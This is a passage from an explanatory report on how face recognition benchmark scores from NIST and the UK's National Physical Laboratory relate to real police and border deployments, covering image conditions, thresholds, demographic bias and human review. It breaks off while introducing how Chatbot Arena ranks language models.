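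The evaluator would choose a fixed set of images, run the submitted library on them and record the scores. The customer would later run the same images through the installed product. Suppose three pairs of photographs scored 0.912, 0.447 and 0.683 in the test. If the product returns the same scores, it is probably the same version. If it returns 0.934, 0.402 and 0.701, something has changed.

A few more pairs would make a coincidence very unlikely. If a different version had a 1 in 50 chance of reproducing any one score to three decimal places, its chance of reproducing ten would be (1/50)^10, or about 1 in 10^17. This assumes the coincidences are independent, which they may not be. If two versions differ only in the face finder, for example, they could give identical scores to every clear portrait. The image set should therefore include faces that are small, turned away or partly hidden.

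Some developers adjust search scores according to the other faces in the database, as NIST explains, so the same two photographs can score differently in two databases. The evaluator can avoid this by using one-to-one comparisons, or by keeping the whole reference database the same as well as the probes. A product may also show scores on a different scale from the submitted library, such as 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1. The customer can then check whether the pairs rank in the same order of similarity, although this is weaker evidence than identical scores. Different hardware can change the last decimal places, so the check has to allow a small tolerance.

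A mismatch may mean that the product uses a different model, but it can also come from a configuration gap, such as the product compressing or cropping photographs before comparing them. Either way, the customer would know to ask the supplier for an explanation before relying on the published result.

A dishonest supplier could defeat the check by programming the product to recognise public images and return the expected scores. Secret images would prevent this. For example, a police force could send its own photographs to NIST, which would run the submitted library on them and return only the scores, not the library. NIST would probably need the developer's permission. Customers of a cloud service could repeat the check every week to catch unannounced updates, which also affect language models.

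NPL already has much of what it would need to do this for British police. It has tested Cognitec's version 5.5 and Corsight's Apollo 4 with photographs that London's Metropolitan Police collected in 2022. The 401 volunteers pictured agreed to let their photographs be used in further police tests of face recognition. If NPL kept the scores from its tests, it could run a few hundred of the same photographs through a force's live system once a year and check whether the scores still match.

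## How much accuracy is lost when the setting changes?

A police force that runs the exact version NIST tested will probably not get NIST's error rates, because its cameras photograph people who are walking, looking away or partly hidden behind others. NIST's results give a first idea of how much these conditions reduce accuracy, because NIST runs the same algorithms on several kinds of photograph.

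### The same algorithms on worse photographs

In NIST's easiest search test, the probes and the database photographs are both mugshots. NIST (2021) added tests in which the database holds visa portraits and the probes come from an airport immigration lane or a registered-traveller kiosk. The table shows miss rates from March 2023, which Neurotechnology published with its own scores beside the best ones. Every search covers 1.6 million faces. In the two middle columns, the thresholds give an FPIR of 0.3 percent. The last column uses no threshold and shows how often Neurotechnology's algorithm failed to rank the right person first.

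| Probe and database | Best FNIR | Neurotechnology's FNIR | Neurotechnology, right person not first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot, mugshot | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.10% |
| Border, visa | 0.16% | 0.72% | 0.14% |
| Webcam, mugshot | 0.65% | 1.82% | 0.77% |
| Border, border (10 or more years apart) | 1.23% | 6.82% | 1.22% |
| Kiosk, visa | 4.77% | 24.12% | 5.10% |
| Profile, mugshot | 5.89% | 16.00% | 5.81% |

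The best algorithm misses only slightly more people with border photographs than with mugshots, even though most border photographs are only 320 by 240 pixels, many have low contrast, and some show other people in the background. Kiosk photographs are the same size, but the best miss rate with them is almost 50 times the one for mugshots. This is probably because the kiosk's camera, which sits above a touchscreen and takes the picture without checking the person's pose, catches people looking down, sometimes by more than 45 degrees. It also crops tall people's heads, often just above the eyes. A kiosk that waited for people to look up would probably recover much of the lost accuracy without any change to the algorithm.

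In the kiosk test, Neurotechnology's algorithm missed 24 percent of people when a match had to reach a threshold score, but it failed to rank the right person first in only 5 percent of searches. In at least 19 percent of searches, it ranked the right person first with a score below the threshold. How much accuracy is lost with a worse photograph therefore depends on whether the customer uses a threshold.

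The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, puts the best miss rate for mugshots at 0.05 percent, half the 2023 figure. With kiosk photographs, the leading mugshot algorithm missed about one person in 30. The federation calls this an 18-fold increase from one in 500, but the increase from 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000, is more than 60-fold. The size of the increase is uncertain, but a kiosk operator can expect a miss rate of around 3 percent from a very good algorithm.

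Accuracy has also improved more on some kinds of photograph than on others. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (2025), by Klare, chief scientist at the developer ROC, compared the ten best recent algorithms in NIST's one-to-one test with the ten best that were more than three years old. Error rates had hardly changed on mugshots, but had fallen by a factor of about 1.5 on border photographs, 1.3 on kiosk photographs and more than 3 on faces turned over 45 degrees. One developer's 2025 release cut its errors by 6.9 percent in comparisons of border and kiosk photographs and by 66.6 percent in searches with profile photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025). Buyers therefore need to know which kind of photograph was used to measure a claimed improvement.

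Accuracy also falls as photographs age, especially photographs of children. In his 2026 talk, Grother showed results for a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm that searched for people whom border cameras had first photographed as young teenagers. Ten years after the first photograph, the algorithm missed 15.5 percent of the women and 22.3 percent of the men.

NIST's comparison may still understate the loss of accuracy in two ways. It holds the false alarm rate at 0.3 percent for every kind of photograph, so all the lost accuracy shows up as misses. A customer who uses one fixed threshold may also get more false alarms, since Grother's slides show both kinds of error rising as a face turns away from the camera. Real databases also contain more unusable images than NIST's. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2020 that users should add an error rate for stored images that no algorithm could match, such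 as sideways pictures, pictures with no face, or pictures of a face printed on a shirt.

### Does the ranking survive?

If every algorithm lost accuracy in the same proportion, a buyer could still use mugshot results to choose a supplier. Among the top developers, mugshot results are a fairly good guide. In February 2023, four developers between them took first place in all eight of NIST's search tests, Biometric Update reported. Idemia led in the largest mugshot search, SenseTime with webcam photographs, and NEC with mugshots taken at least 12 years apart. CloudWalk led with border, kiosk and profile photographs. A buyer who chose Idemia for its mugshot score would not have got the best algorithm for a kiosk, but would have got one from a developer in a group that did well across the tests.

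More recent results look similar. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that ROC's new algorithm came fourth on mugshots in a March 2026 update of the one-to-one test. It stayed in the top ten in several other categories and did worst on faces turned 45 degrees or more, where it came 14th. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security announced that it led on both border photographs and mugshots.

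Below the leaders, mugshot scores are much less informative about accuracy on other kinds of photographs. In April 2023, 45 of 105 algorithms found the right person in more than 99 percent of mugshot searches, but only three did so with webcam photographs, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*. A police force that required 99 percent on mugshots would have had little idea which of the 45 worked well with a webcam. Klare found that only two developers were in the top ten on all seven image sets in the one-to-one test. One of them had the second-lowest average error overall but was fifth in NIST's online table, which sorts by error on border photographs.

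NIST's study of aircraft boarding contains a clearer reversal. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) simulated 567 departing flights with 420 passengers each. For each flight, they built a database of photographs taken when the passengers entered the United States and searched it with photographs taken when passengers left. They set the thresholds so that one in 3,333 searches for people not on the flight would return a match.

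The best algorithm in the simulation, from VisionLabs, missed 0.13 percent of passengers and missed no one on 428 of the 567 flights. When the database held several earlier photographs of a traveller, about six on average, it missed 0.02 percent and made no errors on 545 flights. NEC-3, one of the two most accurate algorithms in NIST's large mugshot searches of 2018, ranked 23rd of the 29 algorithms in the simulation. It missed 1.29 percent of passengers with one stored photograph each, or about five per flight.

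Age doesn't explain NEC-3's result. Although it was more than two years old by then, it was still among the top five on mugshots against the same newer competitors, and a Microsoft algorithm that reached NIST one day before it, in October 2018, missed only 0.71 percent of passengers. The mugshot result was a poor guide to the ranking at the gate, and an airport that chose NEC-3 because of it would have had about ten times as many misses as with the best algorithm available. The airport would still have met the target set by US law, which was to verify 97 percent of departures, because NEC-3 recognised 98.7 percent.

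The size of the database also changed the ranking. Grother and colleagues repeated the simulation with 42,000 people in the database, as at a central security checkpoint. NEC-3 missed 1.78 percent and rose to 12th. The miss rate of an older Neurotechnology algorithm went from 2 percent to 32 percent.

The test still used stored photographs. NIST did not know which camera had taken each one, or where and when, so it couldn't reconstruct real flights, and it warned that the photographs might not represent those taken at an actual gate. In 2019 there was a plan to give NIST or another laboratory real images together with the algorithm in use, so that the test would also cover the deployed version. The plan was not carried out, partly because of the COVID pandemic.

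### Losses at the camera

Every NIST search test starts with a photograph, so the results don't count cases where a camera fails to photograph someone. The US Department of Homeland Security covers these failures in staged tests called Biometric Technology Rallies, in which volunteers walk past real cameras at a facility in Maryland.

For the 2022 rally, the department recruited 575 volunteers and combined four camera systems with ten matching algorithms. The volunteers went through in groups of two and four while eight to ten other people walked past in adjacent lanes. Each camera system had to submit one good photograph of each person in the group and ignore the bystanders, and each algorithm had to identify the people photographed.

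The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that the best of the 40 combinations identified 97.4 percent of people, the median 93 percent, and the worst about 60 percent in groups of four. The department attributed about 97 percent of the errors to the cameras and 3 percent to the algorithms. If that split holds for the median combination, it failed to identify nearly seven of every 100 people because of the camera and about 0.2 because of the algorithm.

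The choice of camera largely decided which combinations of camera and algorithm succeeded. Seventeen combinations identified more than 95 percent of people in groups of two, and all 17 used one of the same two camera systems. Nine of the ten algorithms reached that target with at least one camera. The two cameras could form only 20 combinations with the ten algorithms, so at least 17 of 20 succeeded with these cameras, compared with none of 20 with the others. A buyer who studied NIST's rankings closely but picked a camera from a catalogue would have focused on the component that mattered less.

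The rally shows how a vendor can quote a high score for a system that misses many people. In 2021, when nobody wore a mask, 26 of 50 combinations of camera and algorithm correctly identified more than 99 percent of the photographs that the cameras submitted. If a camera gets a usable picture of 90 people out of 100 and the algorithm identifies 99 percent of those, the vendor can advertise 99 percent even though the system has recognised only 89 people. The camera's errors can't be fully separated from the algorithm's, because a better algorithm can identify someone from a poor photograph. The rally's volunteers also wanted the system to work.

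Video is harder still, and NIST has published less about it. It tested face recognition in video in 2015, using footage that included an airport, a convenience store and business meetings. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) describes a new round that adds outdoor footage, cameras on high platforms pointing steeply down, and people more than 300 metres away. NIST sent developers reports on their own algorithms in June 2024, after the first phase, and planned to send more in September. It planned to publish a report by early 2025 but doesn't appear to have done so. Police forces buying these products therefore don't know how they did on footage that resembles a street camera's, although the developers do. Klare has urged NIST to add video to its continuous tests, arguing that algorithms are still improving fastest on video.

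### Four true alerts and ten false ones

London's Metropolitan Police tried live face recognition on the city's streets before adopting it. Independent reviewers could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct, according to Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*. Some of the other 34 may have been correct but unverifiable. Still, street tests of earlier versions of NeoFace, the NEC software that the force uses, had found a false alarm rate of about 0.1 percent, which sounds incompatible with a confirmed share of 19 percent.

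Both figures can be right because they have different denominators. The FPIR is the share of people not on the watchlist who set off a false alert, while the share of correct alerts is measured only among people who set off an alert. Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera and five of them are on the watchlist. With a TPIR of 80 percent and an FPIR of 0.1 percent, the system finds four of the five and raises about ten false alerts among the other 9,995, so about 29 percent of its alerts are correct. Critics can therefore be right that most of the people flagged are not on the watchlist, even when the police are right that the system wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the people who are not on it.

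In general, if w is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist,

share of alerts that are correct = (TPIR × w) / (TPIR × w + FPIR × (1 − w)).

When w is tiny, even a small FPIR produces more false alerts than true ones. With 50 wanted people in the crowd instead of five, the same system would raise 40 true alerts and ten false ones, so 80 percent would be correct. A technology evaluation alone therefore can't predict the share of alerts that will be correct, because no laboratory knows how many wanted people will walk down a given street. The earlier versions of NeoFace found about 72 percent of the people they should have found. At that rate, and with an FPIR of 0.1 percent, 19 percent of alerts would be correct if about one passer-by in 3,000 were on the watchlist, a plausible proportion for a busy shopping street.

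If the police remove 90 percent of the names on a watchlist at random, false alerts fall by about 90 percent, but so does the number of people in the crowd who are on the list, and the share of correct alerts stays about the same. That share rises only if the police keep the people most likely to pass the camera.

At a boarding gate, the proportions are reversed, because almost everybody is on the passenger list. If 419 of 420 people belong on the flight, NEC-3 would recognise about 414 of them and have a one in 3,333 chance of admitting the person who doesn't. Practically every match would be correct, even though NEC-3 was one of the weaker algorithms in that simulation. An airport's success with face recognition is therefore weak evidence of how often a police officer will stop the wrong person.

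### NeoFace in London and Cardiff

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police ran the most informative street test so far with the National Physical Laboratory in 2022. According to Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), both forces were already convinced from NIST's results that they had a high-performing algorithm, and they wanted to learn how well it worked in operation. They followed the order of testing that NIST scientists had recommended in 2000, but ran the operational test only after buying the software.

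*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes a test with 405 volunteers, recruited mostly through agencies for acting extras but also from police cadets. The testers sent them through the crowds at four police deployments in London and one in Cardiff. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every walk past the cameras, so the testers knew who had been there. Nobody can work out a miss rate for Essex because that information is missing.

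To avoid disturbing the police operations, the testers recorded the video and later replayed it through the version of NeoFace that both forces used. They searched for each face in a database of about 178,000 custody photographs, to which they had added custody-style portraits of the volunteers. They also took ordinary photographs of the volunteers, including selfies and outdoor snapshots on mobile phones, and ran those through the same matching algorithm.

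NeoFace ranked the right person first in all of about 4,000 searches with still photographs, but it recognised the volunteers on 89 percent of about 4,000 walks in the street video. Almost all of this loss came from filming people in a moving crowd. Very little came from the video test's score threshold of 0.60, which the still test did not have. Only 13 of the still searches gave the right person a score below 0.653, so even with that stricter threshold, the software would have missed about 0.3 percent of people in still photographs, compared with 11 percent on the street.

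The number of false matches, by contrast, hardly changed between the still searches and the video. In the still searches, ten wrong faces scored above 0.60, excluding a pair of identical twins. In the video, volunteers triggered false alerts on ten or twelve walks, depending on the settings. A likely explanation is that NeoFace discards faces that are too small or turned too far from the camera before searching for them, so a bad image produces a miss rather than a false alert. When the testers relaxed those settings for the London footage, the TPIR rose from 85 to 89 percent and the FPIR from 0.25 to 0.30 percent.

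The same groups of people were also prone to false matches in both tests. At a lower threshold of 0.56, two-thirds of the volunteers with false matches were Black, in the stills as well as in the video, although Black volunteers made fewer than a third of the walks. Mansfield suggests that a police force might use still photographs to check a watchlist for this kind of bias before using it on the street. For this algorithm, a test on stills was a useful guide to false alerts but a very poor guide to misses. However, ten false alerts are too few to establish more than the rough size of the rate, and other software may filter faces differently.

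Mansfield found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at thresholds of 0.60 and above. But at 0.60 only six or seven volunteers had any false alerts, and none of them was white, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

With a watchlist of 10,000, which is closer to what London police use, Mansfield estimates one false alert for every 6,000 people who pass. In the example above, with five wanted people among 10,000 passers-by, the system would raise four or five true alerts and one or two false ones, so nearly three-quarters of alerts would be correct. Earlier versions of NeoFace raised one false alert per 1,000 people with a much shorter watchlist. The streets and volunteers differed, but much of an improvement this large must come from better software.

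The hit rate averaged 89 percent but varied by day, with 83 percent on the busiest day in Oxford Street and 94 percent in Cardiff. When more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, it averaged 85 percent, compared with 91 percent at quieter times. On the busiest day, NeoFace recognised 91 percent of volunteers taller than 170 centimetres but only 77 percent of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them. No score on portraits could have predicted this, because nobody blocks the camera's view in a portrait.

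The Cardiff figure also depends on settings chosen after the event. On a 33-degree afternoon the heat knocked out the cameras, and staff hurriedly set up a replacement that captured smaller faces at worse angles. NeoFace recognised far fewer people until the testers replayed the video with looser settings, which the officers in Cardiff could not do that afternoon. Choosing settings after seeing the footage probably made the London results look a little better too.

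Two more features of the test made it easier than real police work. The testers took studio-style watchlist portraits of the volunteers alongside the deployments, whereas a wanted person's custody photograph may be years old. They also told the volunteers not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera, which many Londoners do and someone avoiding the police would do. However, saving the video in a compressed format may have reduced accuracy somewhat in the test. On balance, the hit rate for wanted people is probably lower than 89 percent.

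### Corsight in Essex

The laboratory has since tested Corsight's Apollo 4 in the same way, with the same data. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* covers thresholds of 50, 55 and 63 and watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 images. At 55 and 63, the testers found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups in hits or false alerts. The summary does not give the overall hit or false alert rate.

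This is much better evidence for Essex Police than the NIST scores Corsight gave them during procurement, because it covers one-to-many searches in street video and one of the thresholds, 55, is the force's own. But central London differs from Essex, and the caution about small numbers of false alerts may apply here too.

Operational figures that Essex Police released in 2026 show far fewer false alerts than the tests would predict. The force had four false alerts among nearly 2.6 million faces, or about one in 650,000, and about 99 percent of its alerts were correct. At the 0.1 percent FPIR of the earlier NeoFace versions, the same crowds would have set off about 2,600 false alerts. At the rate Mansfield estimated for the newer NeoFace with a watchlist of 1,000, they would have set off about 43. Part of the difference may arise because Mansfield counted each walk past the camera once, while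 a live system that loses sight of a face and finds it again may count the same person twice. But that could hardly account for a factor of ten. The Essex figures also don't cover misses, which made up nearly all of the accuracy loss in the NeoFace test.

Comparable figures from other places are scarce. The Bipartisan Policy Center notes that no independent body tests face recognition in operation at a range of sites and publishes the results. Vendors say they test with their customers, but they often keep the findings private.

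### Do NIST's scores mislead?

Canmetin and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute argue that police and governments justify deployments with benchmark scores that "fail to reflect reality". They say the test photographs are too good, the databases are too small, and the people in them don't represent the people the cameras will scan.

The paper is right about street surveillance photographs, where NeoFace's miss rate rose from zero to 11 percent with the same testers, people and matching algorithm. But it understates how varied NIST's photographs are. It mentions the webcam pictures that NIST has added to its mugshots but not the border and kiosk photographs, and many of the kiosk results are poor.

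Whether the size of NIST's database makes its test too easy depends on the application. Some companies search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet, and for them a test on 12 million is too easy, because false matches become more common as the database grows. But a London police watchlist for street cameras has at most about 10,000 faces. NIST's largest search is over 1,000 times bigger, which is a reason to think its test is too hard for that use. For the best algorithms, misses also increase slowly with database size. In 2023, the lowest miss rate on mugshots was 0.10 percent with 1.6 million people and 0.12 percent with 12 million.

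Canmetin and colleagues point out that the National Physical Laboratory's test underrepresented children. It had few volunteers between 12 and 18 and none under 12, although police have stopped schoolchildren after alerts. All the under-18s came on the most crowded day, so Mansfield could not fully separate the effect of their age from the effect of the crowd.

NIST warns in its reports that readers shouldn't expect mugshot error rates elsewhere. Its defenders can therefore argue that it has only ever promised to measure algorithms, and that the fault lies with whoever quotes the scores without the warning. The scores are also a good guide for some uses. At a staffed border lane, the traveller stands still, faces the camera and wants to be recognised, and NIST has large sets of photographs from such lanes. The Federation of American Scientists, which is otherwise critical of the technology,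 accepts that it can be highly accurate in controlled settings such as passport checks. This defence is sound for border lanes but not for everything in an airport, since kiosks also serve cooperative travellers and produce some of the worst results in NIST's tables.

Canmetin and colleagues want benchmarks built for each use, and secure access for independent researchers to data from real deployments. The main obstacle is identifying the people in the pictures. Governments hold millions of named passport photographs, but the federation points out that no comparable collection exists for photographs taken in difficult conditions. The recordings from London and Cardiff are a small exception, and the laboratory has already used them to test a second company's software. They cover five sunny days in summer 2022, so a police force that wants to know how its cameras perform on a wet November evening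 would have to recruit volunteers and make new recordings.

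## How much do thresholds and human operators change the results?

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, the version that British police use to search custody photographs, and the Home Office published the report in December 2025. Although the police use the same version that the NPL tested, the results don't give the error rates of police searches, because these also depend on the threshold the police choose and on what officers do with the faces the software returns.

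### One algorithm at five thresholds

NPL reused the still photographs from its NeoFace test. It put a custody-style portrait of each of 401 volunteers into a database with about 180,000 real custody photographs ("fillers"). It then ran 3,513 "mated" searches, in which the volunteer's portrait was in the database, and 3,914 "non-mated" searches, in which it was not, so every face returned was wrong.

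Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches, a TPIR of 99.91 percent. Every non-mated search also returns somebody when there is no threshold, so NPL repeated the analysis at five thresholds. The table converts NPL's rates into numbers per 1,000 searches.

| Threshold | People missed, per 1,000 mated searches | Searches returning a false candidate, per 1,000 non-mated searches | The same, for Black women | The same, for white men |
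|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 | 99 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 | 385 | 16 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 | 716 | 84 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR was 0.04 percent for white volunteers, 4.0 percent for Asian volunteers and 5.5 percent for Black volunteers. At those rates, if each group had 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database, an average of 0.4, 40 and 55 searches would return at least one false candidate. The number of wrong faces may be higher, since one search can return several.

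A threshold of 0.90 removed the false candidates, but the software then missed 2 percent of Asian, 9 percent of white and 13 percent of Black volunteers (17 percent of Black men). The stricter threshold replaced one difference between groups with another. The two errors also harm different people, because a miss may leave a crime unsolved, while a false candidate may make someone in the database a suspect.

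### What zero false positives can establish

The software made no false matches at a threshold of 0.90 in 3,914 searches, but its true error rate is unlikely to be zero. By the 3/n rule given earlier, the result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.08 percent, or one in 1,300. The Home Office says police run about 25,000 searches a month. If none of the people they looked for were in the database, that rate would produce up to 19 false matches a month.

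Even this limit is too low, because the rule applies only to independent searches and the volunteers supplied about ten photographs each. Photographs of the same person tend to give the same result. For example, if a volunteer resembles someone in the database, several of her photographs may falsely match that person. If all of each person's photographs succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to only 401 independent trials, and the limit would rise to 0.75 percent.

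The truth is probably between these limits. At 0.80, NPL's standard error for the overall FPIR is 0.5 percentage points, about twice what 3,914 independent searches would give, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent searches. If the same holds at 0.90, the limit is about 0.3 percent.

The figure for white volunteers is even less certain. Its standard error equals the rate itself, 0.04 percent, as it would if a single volunteer had caused all of the group's false positives. Wilding and Boffey reported that, at certain settings, the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. NPL did measure that ratio, but it would have been about 20 if white women had had five times as many false positives, which would still be very few. The test leaves little doubt that Black women had far more false positives, but it can't establish how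 many times more.

The database also contains repeats, with 180,000 filler photographs of only about 116,000 people. A second photograph of the same person is a weaker test than a photograph of someone new. The police database is about 100 times larger, with some 19 million photographs, and has a different mix of people.

This mix could change the bias considerably. NPL used about 30,000 photographs from each combination of sex and three ethnic groups. In the arrest figures it cites, Black women account for about 1 percent of arrests in these groups and white men for 69 percent. If the police database has similar proportions, it holds about 190,000 photographs of Black women, six times as many as the test. It also holds about 13 million of white men, over 400 times as many as the test. If false matches arise only within a group and the formula for FPIR given earlier applies, the FPIR for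 Black women at a threshold of 0.80 would rise from 9.9 percent to nearly 50 percent. For white men, a rate of one in 1,000, which the test could easily have missed, would rise to about 35 percent. This rough calculation suggests that false matches may be much more common in the police database than in the test, and the ratio between groups much smaller.

### The threshold that police chiefs raised and lowered

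Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before NPL's report came out. According to Wilding and Boffey, the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision the following month after forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias, but recorded complaints that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit".

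In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than nine-tenths of the false positives and lost 16 true matches per 1,000. Even raising it from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8 percent of true matches, whereas the number of police searches that returned anyone fell by three-quarters.

One possible explanation is that police images are worse. NPL's photographers retook blurred pictures, and the faces in the test images measured about 200 pixels between the eyes. Police often search with a still from a security camera. A poor image can lower the similarity score of a true match, so a threshold that removes few true matches when the photographs are good may remove most of them when the photographs are bad. NPL notes that users may have to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images.

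The other explanation is that many of the earlier returns were false, and the higher threshold did what it was supposed to do. Either explanation can reproduce the published percentages exactly, as an example with 1,000 searches shows:

- If the images are the problem, 560 of the people sought might be in the database. The software finds all of them at the lower threshold and 140 at the higher one, so the police lose 420 genuine leads.
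- If false returns are the problem, about 152 of the people might be in the database. The software finds practically all of them at first and 140 afterwards, as in NPL's test. The other 408 searches that returned someone had produced only false candidates, and the police lose about 12 genuine leads.

The published data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to disclose the thresholds, so outsiders can't look up the corresponding error rates in NPL's results or repeat the comparison on realistic images. They also haven't published how many of the lost candidates were the right person.

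Scottish figures provide some support for the second explanation. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reports that Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the same database in 2023–24 and obtained 57 positive matches or leads, or 1.5 percent. If Scottish searches returned candidates about as often as searches elsewhere, the great majority of those returns produced no match or lead. Some may still have included the right person, whom an officer failed to recognise or had no reason to pursue. Both explanations are probably partly true. Police could find out how much each contributes by rerunning the original images at both thresholds for solved cases in which other evidence has established who the suspect was.

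The current threshold is probably fairly permissive. The Home Office says that the police setting returns a true match in "over 99%" of searches where one exists. In NPL's results, a rate that high is possible only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where false positives already differed widely between groups. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a page by a company that sells face comparison software, cites police inspectors' figures for the year to March 2026. Of 291,341 searches, 74 percent returned at least one possible match, a higher share than before the brief change in 2024.

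Outside scrutiny of the decision came late. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just learned of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that the police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

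### Amazon's default and its recommendation

An earlier dispute in the United States was also about which threshold a test should use. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition, at its default threshold of 80 percent, to compare the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. Jacob Snow of the ACLU reported the result in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (2018). The 28 false matches make an FPIR of about 5 percent.

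Amazon replied that an 80 percent threshold was suitable for photographs of everyday objects or for social media, and that it advised police to use at least 95 percent. It soon raised that recommendation to 99 percent. Amazon said it found no false matches at that setting when it compared members of Congress with a collection of more than 850,000 faces.

The two results are compatible because the ACLU tested the default settings and Amazon tested the settings it recommends. Even so, finding no false matches among 535 people is compatible with a true rate of up to one in 180.

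Neither test matched the practice of Amazon's best-known police customer. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not use a threshold. Officers there judged the candidates themselves, so the office's false match rate depended on how accurately they judged.

### How well do people catch false candidates?

Reviewing candidates is hard because the software has already picked out the faces most like the probe. Larger databases give the reviewer closer lookalikes to reject.

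In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues measured how often people made errors when checking candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better, but a group of highly trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups. These results are a good reason not to assume that a human check removes nearly all false candidates, though they don't give an error rate for British police, whose images and training differ.

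Reviewers may also defer to the software. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some first saw a label showing that a computer or a person had judged the faces the same or different. The labels moved the volunteers' ratings a full step along the scale towards the earlier decision, but did not change how well they told matching pairs from non-matching ones. An officer who knows the software has returned a face may therefore accept a weaker resemblance than he otherwise would.

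When British police run a search, a trained operator reviews the candidates, and an investigating officer then reviews any match the operator confirms. Suppose each of them rejects 80 percent of false candidates. Of the 99 false returns per 1,000 searches for Black women at a threshold of 0.80, about 20 would pass the first check and about four the second, if the two judgements were independent. They probably aren't, because the investigator sees the same two photographs and knows that a colleague has already found a match. If reviewers reject the same proportion of false candidates for every group, there will be fewer mistakes but the ratio between groups will stay the same. NPL did not test any of this because its study excluded operator review.

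In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales (HMICFRS) published evidence on how the checks work in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account, some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and required further enquiries before they acted on it. Others knew but made too few enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on a match. Some users had also searched with blurred images or images with several faces, which somewhat supports the image explanation for the lost matches.

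The inspectors' findings show that the safeguard sometimes fails, but not how often. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to documents Wilding and Boffey obtained. That is weak reassurance, because nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match, and CaraComp notes that the inspectors found gaps in the search records. An audit by the data protection regulator also raised concerns about training and oversight. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that forces complied less well in these searches than in their use of live cameras.

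*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes wrongful arrests in the United States in which police treated the software's candidate matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, instead of as leads to investigate. No threshold would fully protect people from this practice, because even a strict one lets some false matches through.

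### The Home Office's reply and the replacement

The Home Office responded to NPL's findings mainly by saying that people make the decisions. It said officers must visually check every potential match and look for corroborating evidence before acting, and that these safeguards were in place before the test. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked HMICFRS for an inspection, which later found the checks inadequate.

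The Home Office also pointed to its new algorithm from Idemia, which the National Physical Laboratory (2025) had tested for use in a national face matching service. In December 2025 the Home Office expected the algorithm to become operational in 2026, but its announcement *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) says forces can start rolling it out in 2027. Police could also consider a newer version of the old software. Its maker, Cognitec, told Biometric Update that upgrades since version 5.5 had greatly reduced bias.

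The November announcement calls the new algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The Home Office had earlier said, more carefully, that police can use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The old algorithm also had such settings for false positives. At a threshold of 0.85, NPL found no statistically significant differences between groups, and at 0.90 it found no false positives. Police chiefs had tried a stricter threshold but dropped it within about a month because it returned too few leads. Whether the new algorithm reduces bias in practice will therefore depend partly on which threshold the police choose and whether they keep it when forces ask for more matches.

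## What happens when developers choose which version to submit?

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer before learning which models answered. The research group LMSYS launched the site in May 2023 and later reported over 800,000 votes on more than 90 models (LMSYS, 2024). The site had over 3 million votes by its second anniversary. Its operators called themselves LMArena in 2025 and now go by Arena.

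Voters bring their own questions, so the gap between the test setting and deployment is probably smaller than in an exam with fixed questions. But developers choose which version of a model to submit, and they may try out several in private first.

### From votes to scores

Arena treats each vote as a match and fits the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors by their results against each other. If models i and j have scores R_i and R_j, the probability that a voter prefers i is

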